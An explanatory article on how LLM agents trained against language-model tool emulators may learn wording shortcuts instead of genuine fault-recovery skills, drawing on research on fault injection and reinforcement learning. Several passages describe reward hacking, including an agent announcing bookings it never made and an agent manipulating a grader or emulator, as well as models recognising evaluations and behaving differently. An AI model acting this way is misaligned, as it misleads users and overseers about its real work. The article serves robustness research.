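# Shortcut learning from stylistic artifacts in language-model-emulated faults

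## How language models supply the failures that agents train on

A language-model agent is a language model that can operate outside software, such as a search engine, a payment system or an airline's booking service. Developers call each of these a tool. Much of an agent's usefulness depends on how it handles tools, especially when one fails.

Agents learn to handle tool failures through practice, and more and more of that practice happens without real tools. Instead, a second language model, called the tool emulator, writes what each tool would have returned, including failures. This is cheap and fast, and agents trained this way often do better on standard tests. But failures pose a particular problem, because language models have habits of wording. An agent that sees thousands of failures worded by the same emulator may learn a shortcut, which is a rule that relies on the wording instead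 of what went wrong and stops working when the wording changes.

### Tool calls and trajectories

A user asks a software travel agent for a Friday flight to Lisbon. The agent searches, picks a fare and produces a tool call, which is the name of a tool plus its arguments in a fixed format: `book_fare(fare_id="F-381", passenger="A. Ferreira")`. The booking service runs and returns a reply, usually short structured text containing a confirmation number or an error. The surrounding program adds the reply to a running record, which the agent reads before its next move.

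A trajectory is the record of an agent's interaction with a user and tools. *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides it into three types of step: a user's query, an agent's action (private reasoning, then a tool call or a final answer) and a tool response. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process as repeated appending. Given the trajectory so far, τ, the agent samples an action aₜ, and τ becomes τ ⊕ aₜ. The environment then samples a reply eₜ, and this new τ becomes τ ⊕ eₜ.

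The agent's only information about the outside world is therefore the text in τ. The emulator has more. Tang and colleagues, for instance, put the user's underlying goal in the emulator's prompt, while the agent has to infer that goal from the conversation. When a booking fails, the agent has only the text of the reply to go on, unless it makes another call to find out more.

### Why developers replace live tools

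The first reasons to train agents against an emulator are that live tools are slow and can be expensive. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *GTM* that reinforcement learning can require millions of tool calls. They estimate that a typical web search service takes two to three seconds per query and allows perhaps 100 queries a minute. At that limit, a million queries take almost seven days, whatever hardware the developer owns. Many services also charge for each call, and someone has to write an interface to every tool and repair it when the provider changes something. In one of their experiments, the same training took 33,092 seconds against a live search service and 5,255 seconds against an emulator.

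Sometimes there is no live tool to replace. Zhang and colleagues trained their CM2 agent on synthetic dialogues that mention more than 5,000 tools, without any running software behind them.

Failures are simulated partly because good services rarely fail. If one call in a thousand times out, ten thousand training calls contain about ten timeouts, and an airline won't break its booking system to train someone else's agent. Developers who test agents have the same problem, and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a library for building agents, has a component for it. ADK's *Environment simulation for evaluations* describes how a developer can intercept a tool call and return a chosen error instead. The developer can set the error's probability and fix the random seed so that the same failure occurs on every run.

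### The Generalist Tool Model

Ren and colleagues' emulator, the Generalist Tool Model (GTM), for example, is a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It reads a description of a tool (name, purpose, parameters and their types, and expected response format) and the arguments the agent supplied. In longer exchanges, it also reads the earlier conversation. It then writes the text that the tool would have returned. To emulate a different tool, a developer changes the description in the prompt.

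To train GTM, Ren and colleagues had another language model write a large number of calls paired with replies. They started from a few fields such as finance and healthcare, then prompted the model to extend the list, split it into subfields and invent tools for each subfield. They added tools from two existing datasets and removed near-duplicates, which left more than 20,000 tools. For each tool, the model wrote plausible arguments and a matching output. Every pair then had to pass checks for correct format, for contradictions among the arguments and for whether the output made sense given the input. For longer exchanges, they grouped related tools and had the model write dialogues in which later calls draw on earlier ones. They then fine-tuned an existing open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the result. GTM's simulated replies from a weather service or a bank are therefore based mostly on what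 another language model wrote.

The training data also contain errors. Ren and colleagues corrupted valid calls in four ways: a value of the wrong type, a missing required parameter, a parameter that does not exist, and a value of the right type that makes no sense. The language model then wrote an error message explaining the problem. All four are mistakes by the agent, and none are failures such as an overloaded server or a resource that has just disappeared. Ren and colleagues also wanted the messages to be helpful. A larger model judged that GTM both detected the error and explained it helpfully in 86.1% of cases, against 40.2% for the same model before fine-tuning. Helpfulness is a sensible goal for a teaching signal, but a live service may return only a number and a two-word phrase.

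Agents trained on GTM's replies can do well with replies from real tools. In the search experiment, two agents began at a validation score of 0.328. The one trained on GTM peaked at 0.418 and the one trained on the live service at 0.424. Results were worse for a retrieval tool that Ren and colleagues had kept out of GTM's training data. The score of the agent trained only on GTM reached 0.34 by step 40 and then collapsed, while an agent that switched to the live tool after 30 steps matched the final score of one that had used the live tool throughout. In both experiments, GTM was given the correct answer when it composed its replies, which a general emulator would not have. The scores also measure how well agents find answers and don't isolate recovery from a failed call.

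### Three ways to produce a fault

The simplest method uses no language model at all. A program sits between agent and tool, and now and then returns a fixed error in place of the tool's reply. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give a full recipe. Their program triggers a fault on 20% of calls and draws the type from this distribution (the numbers 500 and 429 are status codes, with which web services report how a request went):

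| Fault type | Share of triggered faults | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 30% | A timeout error |
| Error response | 25% | Code 500: something broke inside the server |
| Rate limit | 20% | Code 429: the caller is sending requests too fast |
| Network error | 15% | A notice that the service could not be reached |
| Partial failure | 5% | Incomplete or truncated data |
| Invalid response | 3% | Malformed or unreadable data |
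| Empty response | 2% | Nothing |

The 20% fault rate overstates how often an agent sees a fault. In the published pseudocode, the program retries a failed call up to three times, with chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%, before it passes the fault to the agent. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so a fault reaches the agent on about 2% of calls. Rabanser and colleagues used the recipe to test 15 models, not to train any, and found that most of them lost little accuracy. If the experiments ran as the pseudocode reads, that result is not surprising, because the agents saw so few faults.

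All seven types are also problems with the infrastructure or the data that came through it. None covers a valid request for something that no longer exists. A program can return that kind of failure just as easily, and the ADK documentation has an example that returns a 404 code with the message "Item not found." for only one particular item. But a program cannot easily write a fitting error for a tool and a situation that its developer never thought of.

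Developers use a prompted emulator, a general-purpose language model instructed to behave like a tool. Simia, which Tang and colleagues compare with their own method, uses proprietary models in this role. Tang and colleagues use Qwen3-8B, a free model with 8 billion parameters, which also writes the tasks, simulates the user and grades the outcome. Zhang and colleagues' CM2 emulator first looks for an identical call in the recorded dialogue and replays the recorded reply if it finds one. Otherwise, it prompts a language model with examples of calls and replies from the same dialogue. The prompt instructs the model to act as a silent executor of functions, to keep errors minimal and in the format of the examples, and to offer no guidance on how to fix a call.

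ADK lets a developer combine the two methods on a single tool. It checks the fixed errors first, and a language model writes the reply when none of them applies. The same component tracks what the session has created, so a request for an order nobody placed produces a not-found error. That failure depends on what the agent did earlier, whereas Rabanser and colleagues' faults occur at random.

Tang and colleagues argue that a prompted emulator need not be very faithful, but their argument suits successful replies better than failures. If an emulated weather service reports light rain in Seattle on a dry day, the agent still learns to pick the right tool, pass the right city and date, and read the returned fields. Their results give this some support. When they trained Qwen3-8B in an environment that another copy of Qwen3-8B had written, it improved on all six of their test sets, for example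 from 39.88 to 46.38 on tool use over several turns. After a failed call, however, the right next move depends on what the reply implies about the cause, so a plausible but muddled error can teach the wrong move. When Tang and colleagues had a stronger model grade 100 trajectories, the simulation's tool replies received the lowest of six scores, 3.77 out of 5.

The remaining method is to fine-tune an emulator on errors rather than only instruct it to write them. GTM is one example. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes another, a 32-billion-parameter error simulator fine-tuned on about 2,000 examples whose messages Claude Sonnet 4 wrote. Such an emulator probably picks up the style of the model that wrote its examples. A developer can change a prompted emulator's style by editing the prompt, but changing a fine-tuned emulator's style requires new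 training data.

### How an agent learns from the replies

Developers train agents on these replies in two main ways, often one after the other. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect finished trajectories and adjust the agent's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that, at each step, it is more likely to do what the recorded agent did. Ren and colleagues note that this imitation carries over poorly to new situations.

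In reinforcement learning the agent produces its own trajectories, each trajectory earns a reward, and the training algorithm makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. Tang and colleagues give one reward for the whole trajectory, −1, 0 or 1. A popular algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with each other:

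advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes actions in attempts with a positive advantage more probable and actions in the other attempts less probable. It doesn't tell the agent why an attempt went well. If attempts that retry after a certain reply tend to land in the better half of the group, the agent will retry more often after similar replies, and the similarity can be in their cause or in their phrasing.

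A trajectory mixes the agent's words with the tool's, and an agent has no need to learn to write booking confirmations. Developers therefore commonly apply loss masking, which leaves the tool's words out of the training target. For supervised fine-tuning, with xₜ for the word (strictly, the word fragment) at position t and π for the probability that the agent gives it:

loss = − Σₜ mₜ · log π(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

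The mask mₜ is 1 where the agent wrote xₜ and 0 where the tool did. Reinforcement learning uses the same mask and weights each remaining term by the advantage. The mask removes the tool's tokens as prediction targets but leaves them in the context the agent reads before it acts. Masking therefore stops the agent from learning to write like the emulator, but the agent can still learn to react to the emulator's style.

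### A booking that fails for two reasons

Suppose the travel agent's `book_fare` call fails. The fault may be transient, such as a brief overload of the service, in which case the agent should try again because a repeated call can succeed. If the fare no longer exists, the fault is permanent. The same call will always fail, so the agent should search for another fare. The replies below are invented, and the terse ones follow the format of ADK's examples.

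| What went wrong | Right next action | Terse service reply (invented) | As an emulator might write it (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service briefly overloaded | Retry the call | `{"error_code": 503, "error_message": "Service temporarily unavailable."}` | "It looks like the booking system is handling a high volume of requests right now. Your reservation has not gone through. Please try again in a few moments." |
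| Fare no longer exists | Search again | `{"error_code": 404, "error_message": "Fare not found."}` | "Unfortunately, the fare you selected is no longer available. Fares change frequently and may sell out. Please run a new search to see current options." |

To act on the terse replies, the agent has to know that a 503 usually passes and that a missing fare does not come back. It doesn't need that knowledge with the emulator's versions, because each ends by naming the next action, the sort of hint that the CM2 prompt rules out. The emulator's versions also open with different phrases, which have nothing to do with airlines. Suppose the emulator begins every overload message with "It looks like" and every missing-fare message with "Unfortunately". An agent could then earn full reward by responding to the first word alone. If that agent were connected to an airline whose overloaded server replies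 "Unfortunately, we cannot process your request at this time", it would search for new fares while the one it wanted was still on sale.

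## What separates a shortcut from a recovery skill

The term shortcut learning comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as those in the real world. Its simplest example is a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars are always in the top right or bottom left, and moons are in the other two corners. The network does well on new pictures with the same layout, but it does no better than guessing when position no longer indicates the shape.

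An overfitted rule fails on new examples from the same source as its training data, whereas a shortcut works on those examples and fails only when the test differs from the training data in some systematic way. For an agent trained against an emulator, new faults from that emulator come from the same source, so the agent can score well on them with either a shortcut or a recovery skill. The closest case that Geirhos and colleagues discuss is robotics, where a controller often does worse on a real machine than in the simulation it trained in. They suggest that narrow adaptation to details of the simulation may explain the gap.

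Their definition depends on what the designer wanted the system to learn, which they concede is "in the eye of the beholder". Nearly everyone would say that a system shown stars and moons should learn their shapes, but for a failed tool call the designer has to state what the system should learn.

### Changing the fault and changing the wording

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorts tool errors by the action each requires. After a transient error, the agent should repeat the call if that is safe. If the error names a bad value, the agent should correct the value and call again. If the service refuses permission, the agent should stop and tell the user. The paper assigns no fixed action to some errors, such as a missing file, because the right action depends on the circumstances.

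Where a right action exists, an agent with recovery skill chooses its action based on the content of the fault, while an agent that relies on a shortcut responds to the wording. Suppose a booking agent receives a reply with an error code and a sentence. If the code changes from 503 (overloaded) to 404 (not found) but the sentence stays the same, the skilled agent stops retrying and searches for another fare, while the shortcut agent keeps retrying. If the code stays at 503 and only the wording of the sentence changes, the skilled agent keeps retrying, while the shortcut agent switches to a different action.

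In symbols, let c be the fault content, w everything else about the reply (phrasing, layout, timing), and a*(c) the right action. A skilled agent's action A satisfies

A(c, w) = a*(c) for every w

while a pure shortcut has the form A(c, w) = g(w), where g is some rule that mostly agreed with a* during training. Most agents probably fall somewhere in between, so the practical question is how often a change in c or w changes the action.

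The wording half of the criterion has a standard formal version. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to an irrelevant property Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. X(z) is the input as it would have been if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. If X is an error reply and Z is the emulator's style, the equation means that the agent would have made the same move if a different emulator had worded the same fault. But an agent that retries after every failure also satisfies the equation, because it ignores the reply, so the content half of the criterion is needed to rule it out.

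In a recovery skill, the action must change to the right one when the fault's content changes. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), faults that returned partial data led agents to invent an answer in up to 38% of runs, while outright denials tended to make them admit failure. The agents reacted to what had gone wrong, but they recovered correctly in only 19–68% of cases. Language models can also react to form and ignore content. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), models playing students with a particular misconception responded to superficial properties of a teacher's feedback, but hardly at all to whether it addressed their misconception. The experiment involved no tools, but it separates sensitivity to form from sensitivity to content.

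A failure on the wording half shows that the agent depends on form, but not that training on emulated faults caused the dependence. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave models a timed-out call and a valid idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. The prompt also displayed an invalid key. When the prompt called this key an "Alternative key string", OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna retried safely with the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions, but when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key", Luna did so in only 10. The service's rules were the same in both cases, and two other OpenAI models scored 40 out of 40 with either wording. Liu and colleagues caution that the word "recovery" carries meaning of its own, so the change is not purely one of style. The experiment also doesn't link Luna's behaviour to training on emulated faults.

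Woo and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to layout. When a transient error stayed in the tool's message, five of six open models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When the failed exchange was replaced by a note with the same error text in the user's message, those five nearly always responded correctly. An agent can therefore react strongly to form before training begins, so a tester needs to know how it behaved beforehand to attribute such reactions to the emulator.

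### How reward can favour the worse rule

Suppose half the faults in training are transient and half are permanent. The emulator includes "please try again shortly" in 95% of the transient faults and 5% of the permanent ones. An agent that retries if the phrase appears, and otherwise looks for an alternative, is right 95% of the time. An agent that reads the error code is right only 90% of the time, because the codes are sometimes vague or wrong. In deployment, the codes are as reliable as before, but real services use the phrase in 10% of each kind of fault.

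| Rule | Transient, training | Permanent, training | Transient, deployment | Permanent, deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry if the phrase appears | 95% | 95% | 10% | 90% |
| Follow the error code | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The phrase rule's overall accuracy falls to 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 50%, while the code rule stays at 90%. In deployment the phrase is rare, so the agent almost always abandons the call, which is right for permanent faults but wrong for nearly every transient one. If four in five live faults are transient, the phrase rule's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 26%. A developer who tested it only on permanent faults would measure 90% accuracy and miss the problem.

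Once an agent has learned the phrase rule, also learning the codes would earn it no more reward in training. If the errors in the phrase and the code are independent, the two rules disagree on 14% of faults, made up of 9.5% where the phrase is right and 4.5% where the code is right. The best policy is therefore to follow the phrase whenever they conflict, which is the same as using the phrase rule alone. The agent is correctly rewarded only for the right action, but this reward still favours the rule that is worse in deployment.

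Arjovsky and colleagues built an image version of this problem for *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They coloured handwritten digits red or green and trained a network to tell low digits from high ones. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even a network that read every digit perfectly would be right only 75% of the time. *Fishr* (2021), which reuses the test, reports that colour matched the label 90% of the time in one training set and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test set. Ordinary training produced a network that relied mainly on colour and did worse than chance on the test.

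The invented example is an easy case in one respect, because it rewards each choice separately. Many developers reward only the end result. Tang and colleagues, for example, give each trajectory a single score. An agent that retries once after a permanent fault, then searches for another fare, may still book the flight and receive the full reward.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, build this possibility into their definition. An agent relies on a spurious cue if the cue makes it much more likely to pick a certain tool and that tool gives no advantage on the task. The tool needn't do any harm. They measure the effect by asking the agent the same question with and without the cue. One agent had trained on factual questions that all carried a tag resembling a web-index reference. On school maths problems, it searched the web in 40.1% of cases with the tag and 0.9% without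 it. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without, so checking only the answers would have missed most of the change in behaviour. The cue was in the user's question, not in a tool's reply, and Yang and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model once per condition. But the definition also works with "retry" in place of "pick a certain tool".

An agent can also reach a good outcome by luck. Liu and colleagues replayed each decision in three situations that would look the same to the agent: the timed-out call had never run, was still running, or had already finished. With the misleading key label, 41 of Luna's 120 replays ended with the job recorded as complete and done exactly once. Eleven of those came from retries that Luna had no grounds to consider safe and that worked only because the first call had never run.

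### Wording that a service guarantees

A real service usually sends the same sentence every time a given failure occurs, so an agent that learns to rely on that wording is arguably not making a mistake.

Woo and colleagues built an error classifier out of such phrases. For example, it labels an error transient if the text contains "Too Many Requests" or "Service Unavailable", and unrecoverable if it contains "Forbidden". They took the phrases from the documented behaviour of common protocols and libraries, and left out "not available" and the 404 code because services use them for both temporary and permanent conditions. They tested the classifier on ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures that Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) introduced in *When Tools Fail*, whose error messages they had not seen. It led to the correct guidance for 29.8% of explicit errors, the wrong guidance for 3.9%, and none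 for the rest. Standard phrases are fairly reliable where they occur, but an agent that knew only these would often have no guidance.

Whether relying on a phrase is a shortcut or a recovery skill depends on why the phrase accompanies the fault. A web server sends "Service Unavailable" because of a convention that other servers share and that will still hold after training. An emulator's "please try again shortly" may reflect only how that model tends to word errors. The same words can therefore be fault content from one source and a cue from another, and the text alone can't show which. Veitch and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about spurious correlations in general, and leave the analyst to judge each case by the intended use. An agent that will only ever deal with one airline can safely rely on that airline's phrasing, at least until the airline rewrites its messages.

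Conventions also help identify which parts of a reply are dependable. IETF's *Problem Details for HTTP APIs* (2023), an internet standard, defines a format for machine-readable error details. According to http.dev's guide to the format, also titled *Problem Details for HTTP APIs*, the free-text `detail` field is for human readers, and client programs should not parse it. A language-model agent can still read it, and sometimes should. The guide's example gives the time at which an exhausted quota resets, which an agent needs to know before it tries again. The reset time is part of the fault's content, however the service words the sentence.

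### Retrying everything

An agent that retries every failed call passes any test that only rewords transient faults. It doesn't rely on any cue, so it isn't using a shortcut in the narrow sense, although its behavior would fit Geirhos and colleagues' broader definition. It fails the content half of the criterion because it still retries when the fault becomes permanent.

If most training faults are transient, a habit of retrying can look like skill. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) added automatic retries to the weakest of five agents. The agent's success rate rose from as low as 30% to 100% on timeout faults, but stayed at 30% or 40% on faults where the tool returned outdated data. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 69.75% of tasks without faults, 68% with an explicit transient fault and 34.75% with an explicit permanent one. A retry habit doesn't explain all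 of the drop under permanent faults, because they often force the agent to find another route, which is harder in itself.

Retries can also do damage. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) deals with calls that take effect even though the agent receives an error or a timeout. A booking agent that retries such a call without checking may buy two tickets.

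A seemingly fixed habit may still depend on how the conversation is laid out. Woo and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B kept calling tools after unrecoverable errors when they replaced the failed call in its history with a note. It stopped in none of 60 cases, even with the instruction "Do not call any tool again". When they put a new user message after the failed exchange, it stopped in 59 of 60. The model was able to stop, so a test with only one layout would have been misleading.

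### Agents that recognise an exercise

An agent might diagnose faults well whenever something suggests a simulation, and carelessly otherwise. It would have the recovery skill but use it only in some settings. This would be a form of evaluation awareness, which *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes as a model conditioning its reasoning or responses on cues that it is being evaluated.

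Models do seem to have the information they would need. That study trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to separate test prompts from deployment prompts. At the best layer, the probes scored above 0.7 in all six models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) covers 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reports that the signal grows with model size as a power law. Some models also state that they are being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised alignment tests and often understood their purpose. None of this research concerns emulated tool faults, and a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model acts on it.

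An agent can follow a shortcut without representing anything about tests. For example, it can retry whenever it sees "please try again shortly", and it will do the same if a live airline uses the phrase. An agent that recognises tests would react to how realistic the whole situation seems, so familiar phrases from a live service wouldn't restore its good behaviour. It might also do well with a held-out emulator, because the replies would still look simulated. Only a comparison between emulated and live replies with the same fault content would expose its reliance on recognising tests.

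### Reward hacking and lenient emulators

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) defines reward hacking as what happens when optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. The proxy is what the developer measures in place of the true reward, which represents what they want. A booking agent rewarded for announcing a confirmed booking can learn to announce bookings it never made.

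People often use "reward hacking" and "shortcut learning" loosely. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) describes reward hacking as the exploitation of, among other things, "unintended shortcuts" in a reward function, and Geirhos and colleagues treat it as one variety of shortcut learning. For tool faults, a practical way to separate the two is to apply the training reward to the agent's behaviour in deployment. The phrase-following agent's score drops from 95% to 50% once the faults change, so measuring the reward is enough to detect the problem. The agent that announces imaginary bookings still scores well, even though its users have no tickets.

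A shortcut can also count as reward hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which applies when a policy optimised for the proxy achieves less true reward than a base policy, such as the agent before training. Suppose the booking agent handled 70% of live faults correctly before training on the emulator and 50% afterwards. Its shortcut is reward hacking if success on emulated faults is the proxy and success on live faults is the true reward. The remedy would still be different, because a better scoring rule can't help when the existing one already marks every action correctly.

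A shortcut is harder to distinguish from a recovery skill when the emulator is lenient. Suppose an agent gets a "fare not found" error and responds with a booking request that omits the fare number. A live service would reject the request. A lenient emulator might reply that no fare was given and that F-382 and F-390 are available on Friday, and the agent then books F-382. Developers call this kind of behavior simulator hacking. Each of the agent's moves follows from the content of the last reply, so the agent could pass both halves of the criterion on any fixed set of error messages. But it has learned to make the emulator do the search, which a tester would notice only by running whole exchanges against a tool that doesn't offer such help.

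If the reward depends on a correct check of the final booking, the reward is sound and the flaw is in the emulated tool. But some developers, including Tang and colleagues, use the same model to write the tool's replies and grade the outcome. An agent that learned to manipulate that model into giving a better grade would be reward hacking in the ordinary sense.

### Faults that never came up in training

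An agent may also fail because it has never met that kind of fault. The errors in GTM's training data, for example, all stem from the agent's own calls. An agent that had practised only on errors like these might respond to an overloaded server by continually adjusting its arguments. That would be poor recovery, but the emulator's phrasing might not be the cause.

To distinguish a shortcut from a gap in experience, a tester can reword a fault that was common in training. An agent with a gap should still handle it, while an agent with a shortcut may not. The tester can also present a new kind of fault in the emulator's usual style. The agent with the gap is likely to fail, and the agent with the shortcut will do whatever the phrasing suggests, which may happen to be right. This second test is fair only if the new fault has a clear right action. Geirhos and colleagues require the same of any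 test on unfamiliar data, noting that a network trained on photographs has no correct answer to give for white noise.

Both problems can occur in the same agent. Suppose expired payment cards never came up in training, and the emulator adds its usual "please try again shortly" to an expired-card fault. The agent retries the card. More training on expired cards would probably correct that response, but the agent might still retry whenever the phrase appears in other faults.

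## Which cues emulated faults carry, and how to measure them

An error message such as "Please try again shortly" can mislead an agent only if the phrase reliably predicted the right action in training. That depends on the developer's choices, such as which example errors to put in the emulator's prompt, how much information about the task to give the emulator, and when to make a tool fail. Descriptions of several published systems include enough detail about these choices to show which cues they could create. The shortcuts described below are inferences from those designs, not observed behaviour.

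### Phrases copied from the emulator's prompt

A language model writing an error message tends to imitate the examples in its prompt. The prompt for Tang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter emulator contains five example errors, all starting with "Error:". Two concern a call the emulator can't parse, and the others concern a tool that doesn't exist, a missing parameter and a value of the wrong type.

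The prompt also specifies errors only for faulty calls. The emulator first checks that the call parses, the tool exists, the required arguments are present, their types match the specification and their values are plausible. If a check fails, it returns an error that explains the issue; otherwise, it writes realistic output. The instructions don't mention correct calls that fail because a server is overloaded or a fare has sold out. The emulator may still occasionally invent such a failure, but agents trained with it probably see "Error:" almost only after their own mistakes.

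This could teach an agent the shortcut of changing its call whenever a reply starts with "Error:". Suppose a live airline answers a correct booking request with "Error: upstream request timed out". An agent that relies on the shortcut would alter the passenger's name or the fare number, when it only needed to resend the same request. The agent may also fail to recognize a failure if another airline returns only a status code, without the familiar prefix.

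The reward in Tang and colleagues' system could strengthen this habit. Their grader applies more criteria as training gets harder, and one of the later ones is that the agent makes no redundant attempts. If the emulator never produces a transient fault, repeating an identical call never helps, and the grader would probably count it as redundant. The resulting agent would never retry, unlike the one that retries everything.

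A fixed phrase is a cue to the next action only when one kind of fault dominates, as it seems to here. If a developer uses "Error:" for timeouts, sold-out fares and bad arguments alike, and all three are common, the prefix indicates only that something failed. The same condition applies to Fission-GRPO's error simulator, which marks its messages with "ERROR:". A developer can delete such a prefix with one line of code, but the words after the colon also follow the examples in the prompt and are harder to remove.

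### Errors that contain the correction

Some emulators have access to the right answer and include it in the error message. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2026) describes DiGiT-TC, a method for writing training conversations without a running tool to call. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, first writes a sequence of tool calls, then a user request that those calls would satisfy, and later the tools' replies. Developers then fine-tune smaller models on the finished conversations.

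To add a tool error, DiGiT-TC has a model predict the next call. If the prediction differs from the correct call, a model writes a hint about how to fix the difference. DiGiT-TC inserts the hint as the tool's reply, and the correct call follows. In one example, the assistant logs a calorie intake of 0. The tool replies, "The calorie count should reflect actual intake rather than zero", and the assistant then logs 2,120.

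A live calorie tracker would almost certainly have stored the zero, because zero is a valid number and the tracker could not check it against what the user ate. The emulated tool returns an error only because the model that wrote its reply had the correct call for comparison. Crouse and colleagues explain that their method has no underlying world that could make a call fail, so they assume the purpose of an error message is to direct the agent towards the correct solution.

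An agent could learn to follow whatever advice the emulated tool's reply contains, and then not know what to do when a live service returns only an error code. It could also learn that guessing is safe because tools catch wrong values. A booking agent might guess a passenger's date of birth and wait to be corrected, but a live airline would issue the ticket even if the date was wrong. Supervised fine-tuning could make this worse, because it trains the agent to produce the mistaken call unless the developer masks that call from the loss along with the tool's reply.

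DiGiT-TC's tool errors also all have the same remedy, which is to make a different call, because each error follows a wrong call and comes just before the right one. The agent never has to repeat a call unchanged or give up. Crouse and colleagues replace function names with random strings to add variety, which should keep an agent from relying on familiar names but leaves the hints unchanged.

Tang and colleagues regard such hidden knowledge as the main source of improvement in their system. They compare each emulator reply to a message sent through a noisy channel, because it gives the agent some of the emulator's knowledge of the user's goal. When they hid the goal from the simulated user, the simulated tools and the grader, the trained agent's multi-turn score fell from 46.38 to 43.00, still above the untrained model's 39.88. The knowledge therefore seems useful for training, though the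 experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came through the tools' replies.

Helpful messages are a borderline cue because part of a hint is genuine fault content. Real services sometimes return advice on what to change, and an agent should use it when they do, but depending on that advice is a shortcut.

### Timing, number and the choice of tool

Faults can be predictable even if their wording is perfect, because the program that decides when a tool fails may follow a regular schedule. The clearest examples come from evaluations, whose schedules are published in detail. Agents don't learn from an evaluation, so its schedule becomes a cue only if a developer trains agents on it.

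Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested six models on 24 tasks with several user turns each. In each faulty run, the program injected one fault, on the first suitable call at or after the step equal to half the number of user turns, rounded down. Agents usually make more calls than there are turns, so most faults came early. The median fault came at step 3, while the reference solutions had a median of seven calls.

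| Fault | What the agent receives | Median step | Runs in which it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | A timeout error | 2 | 99% |
| Silent corruption | A plausible but wrong value | 2 | 97% |
| Missing tool | A notice that the tool is unavailable | 5 | 71% |
| Schema drift | A rejection of an argument as unknown | 5 | 74% |

The faults in the last two rows came later because they applied to one particular tool, and the program had to wait for the agent to call it. An agent trained on this schedule could learn to retry after early errors, which are timeouts, and do something else after later ones, without reading the message. With a live service, a tool can disappear at step 2 and a timeout can occur at step 5.

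The number of faults is also predictable, because all calls after the injected fault work normally. Kraishan chose this so that the agent always had a way to recover, which is reasonable in a test, but in training it could teach an agent to stop checking replies after the first failure. If "all later calls" includes calls to the missing tool, the schedule would also reward an agent for repeating a call that the reply had described as impossible. The pattern isn't perfect, because the test environments also produce their own errors, such as failed logins and insufficient balances.

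Which tool fails is a subtler cue. For missing tools and schema drift, Kraishan picked the tool from the reference solution, because a fault in a tool that the agent never calls has no effect. An error of either type therefore shows that the agent chose a tool it needed, so an agent could learn to persist with a tool because the tool failed.

Repeating a fault schedule can create a timing cue even when the schedule looks irregular. Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, compared recovery strategies fairly by giving each one the same fault schedules on 100 tasks. But an agent trained repeatedly on those tasks could memorise which call fails in which task. Keeping the same random seed in ADK would have the same effect.

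If the fault schedule changes on every attempt during reinforcement learning, an attempt may score above the others in its GRPO group only because it happened to meet no fault. A developer can avoid much of this problem by using one schedule for all the attempts in a group and a new one the next time the task comes up.

Some training methods also favour certain sequences of tools, whatever the tools return. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *PhGPO*, present a method for tasks that require long sequences of tools. It borrows an idea from ant colonies, where ants follow the scent of successful paths. Each ordered pair of tools has a score, called a pheromone, which rises when the pair occurs in a successful trajectory and decays over time. During training, the method samples the next tool with

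p(next tool) ∝ π(next tool) × τ(last tool, next tool)^β

where π is the agent's own probability after reading the trajectory, τ is the pheromone for this kind of task, and β sets the pheromone's strength.

Suppose a booking call has failed and the agent is equally inclined to repeat it or search for another fare. If the pheromone for moving from booking to searching is four times the pheromone for repeating the booking, and β is 1, the agent searches 80% of the time. The reply affects π but not τ, so the pheromone raises the odds of searching by the same factor whether the fare is sold out or the server is overloaded. Li and colleagues designed the method for planning, where reusing successful sequences makes sense. If the training data contains emulated faults, the method could also turn the failed tool's name into a cue.

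### Layout and length

Emulated errors often look different from emulated successes. In DiGiT-TC, a later call can refer to a field in an earlier reply, such as the first entry in a list of showtimes, so successful replies need named fields, while the published example of an error is an ordinary sentence. Tang and colleagues create a similar contrast by prompting for specific data when a call is valid but giving one-line sentences as examples of errors.

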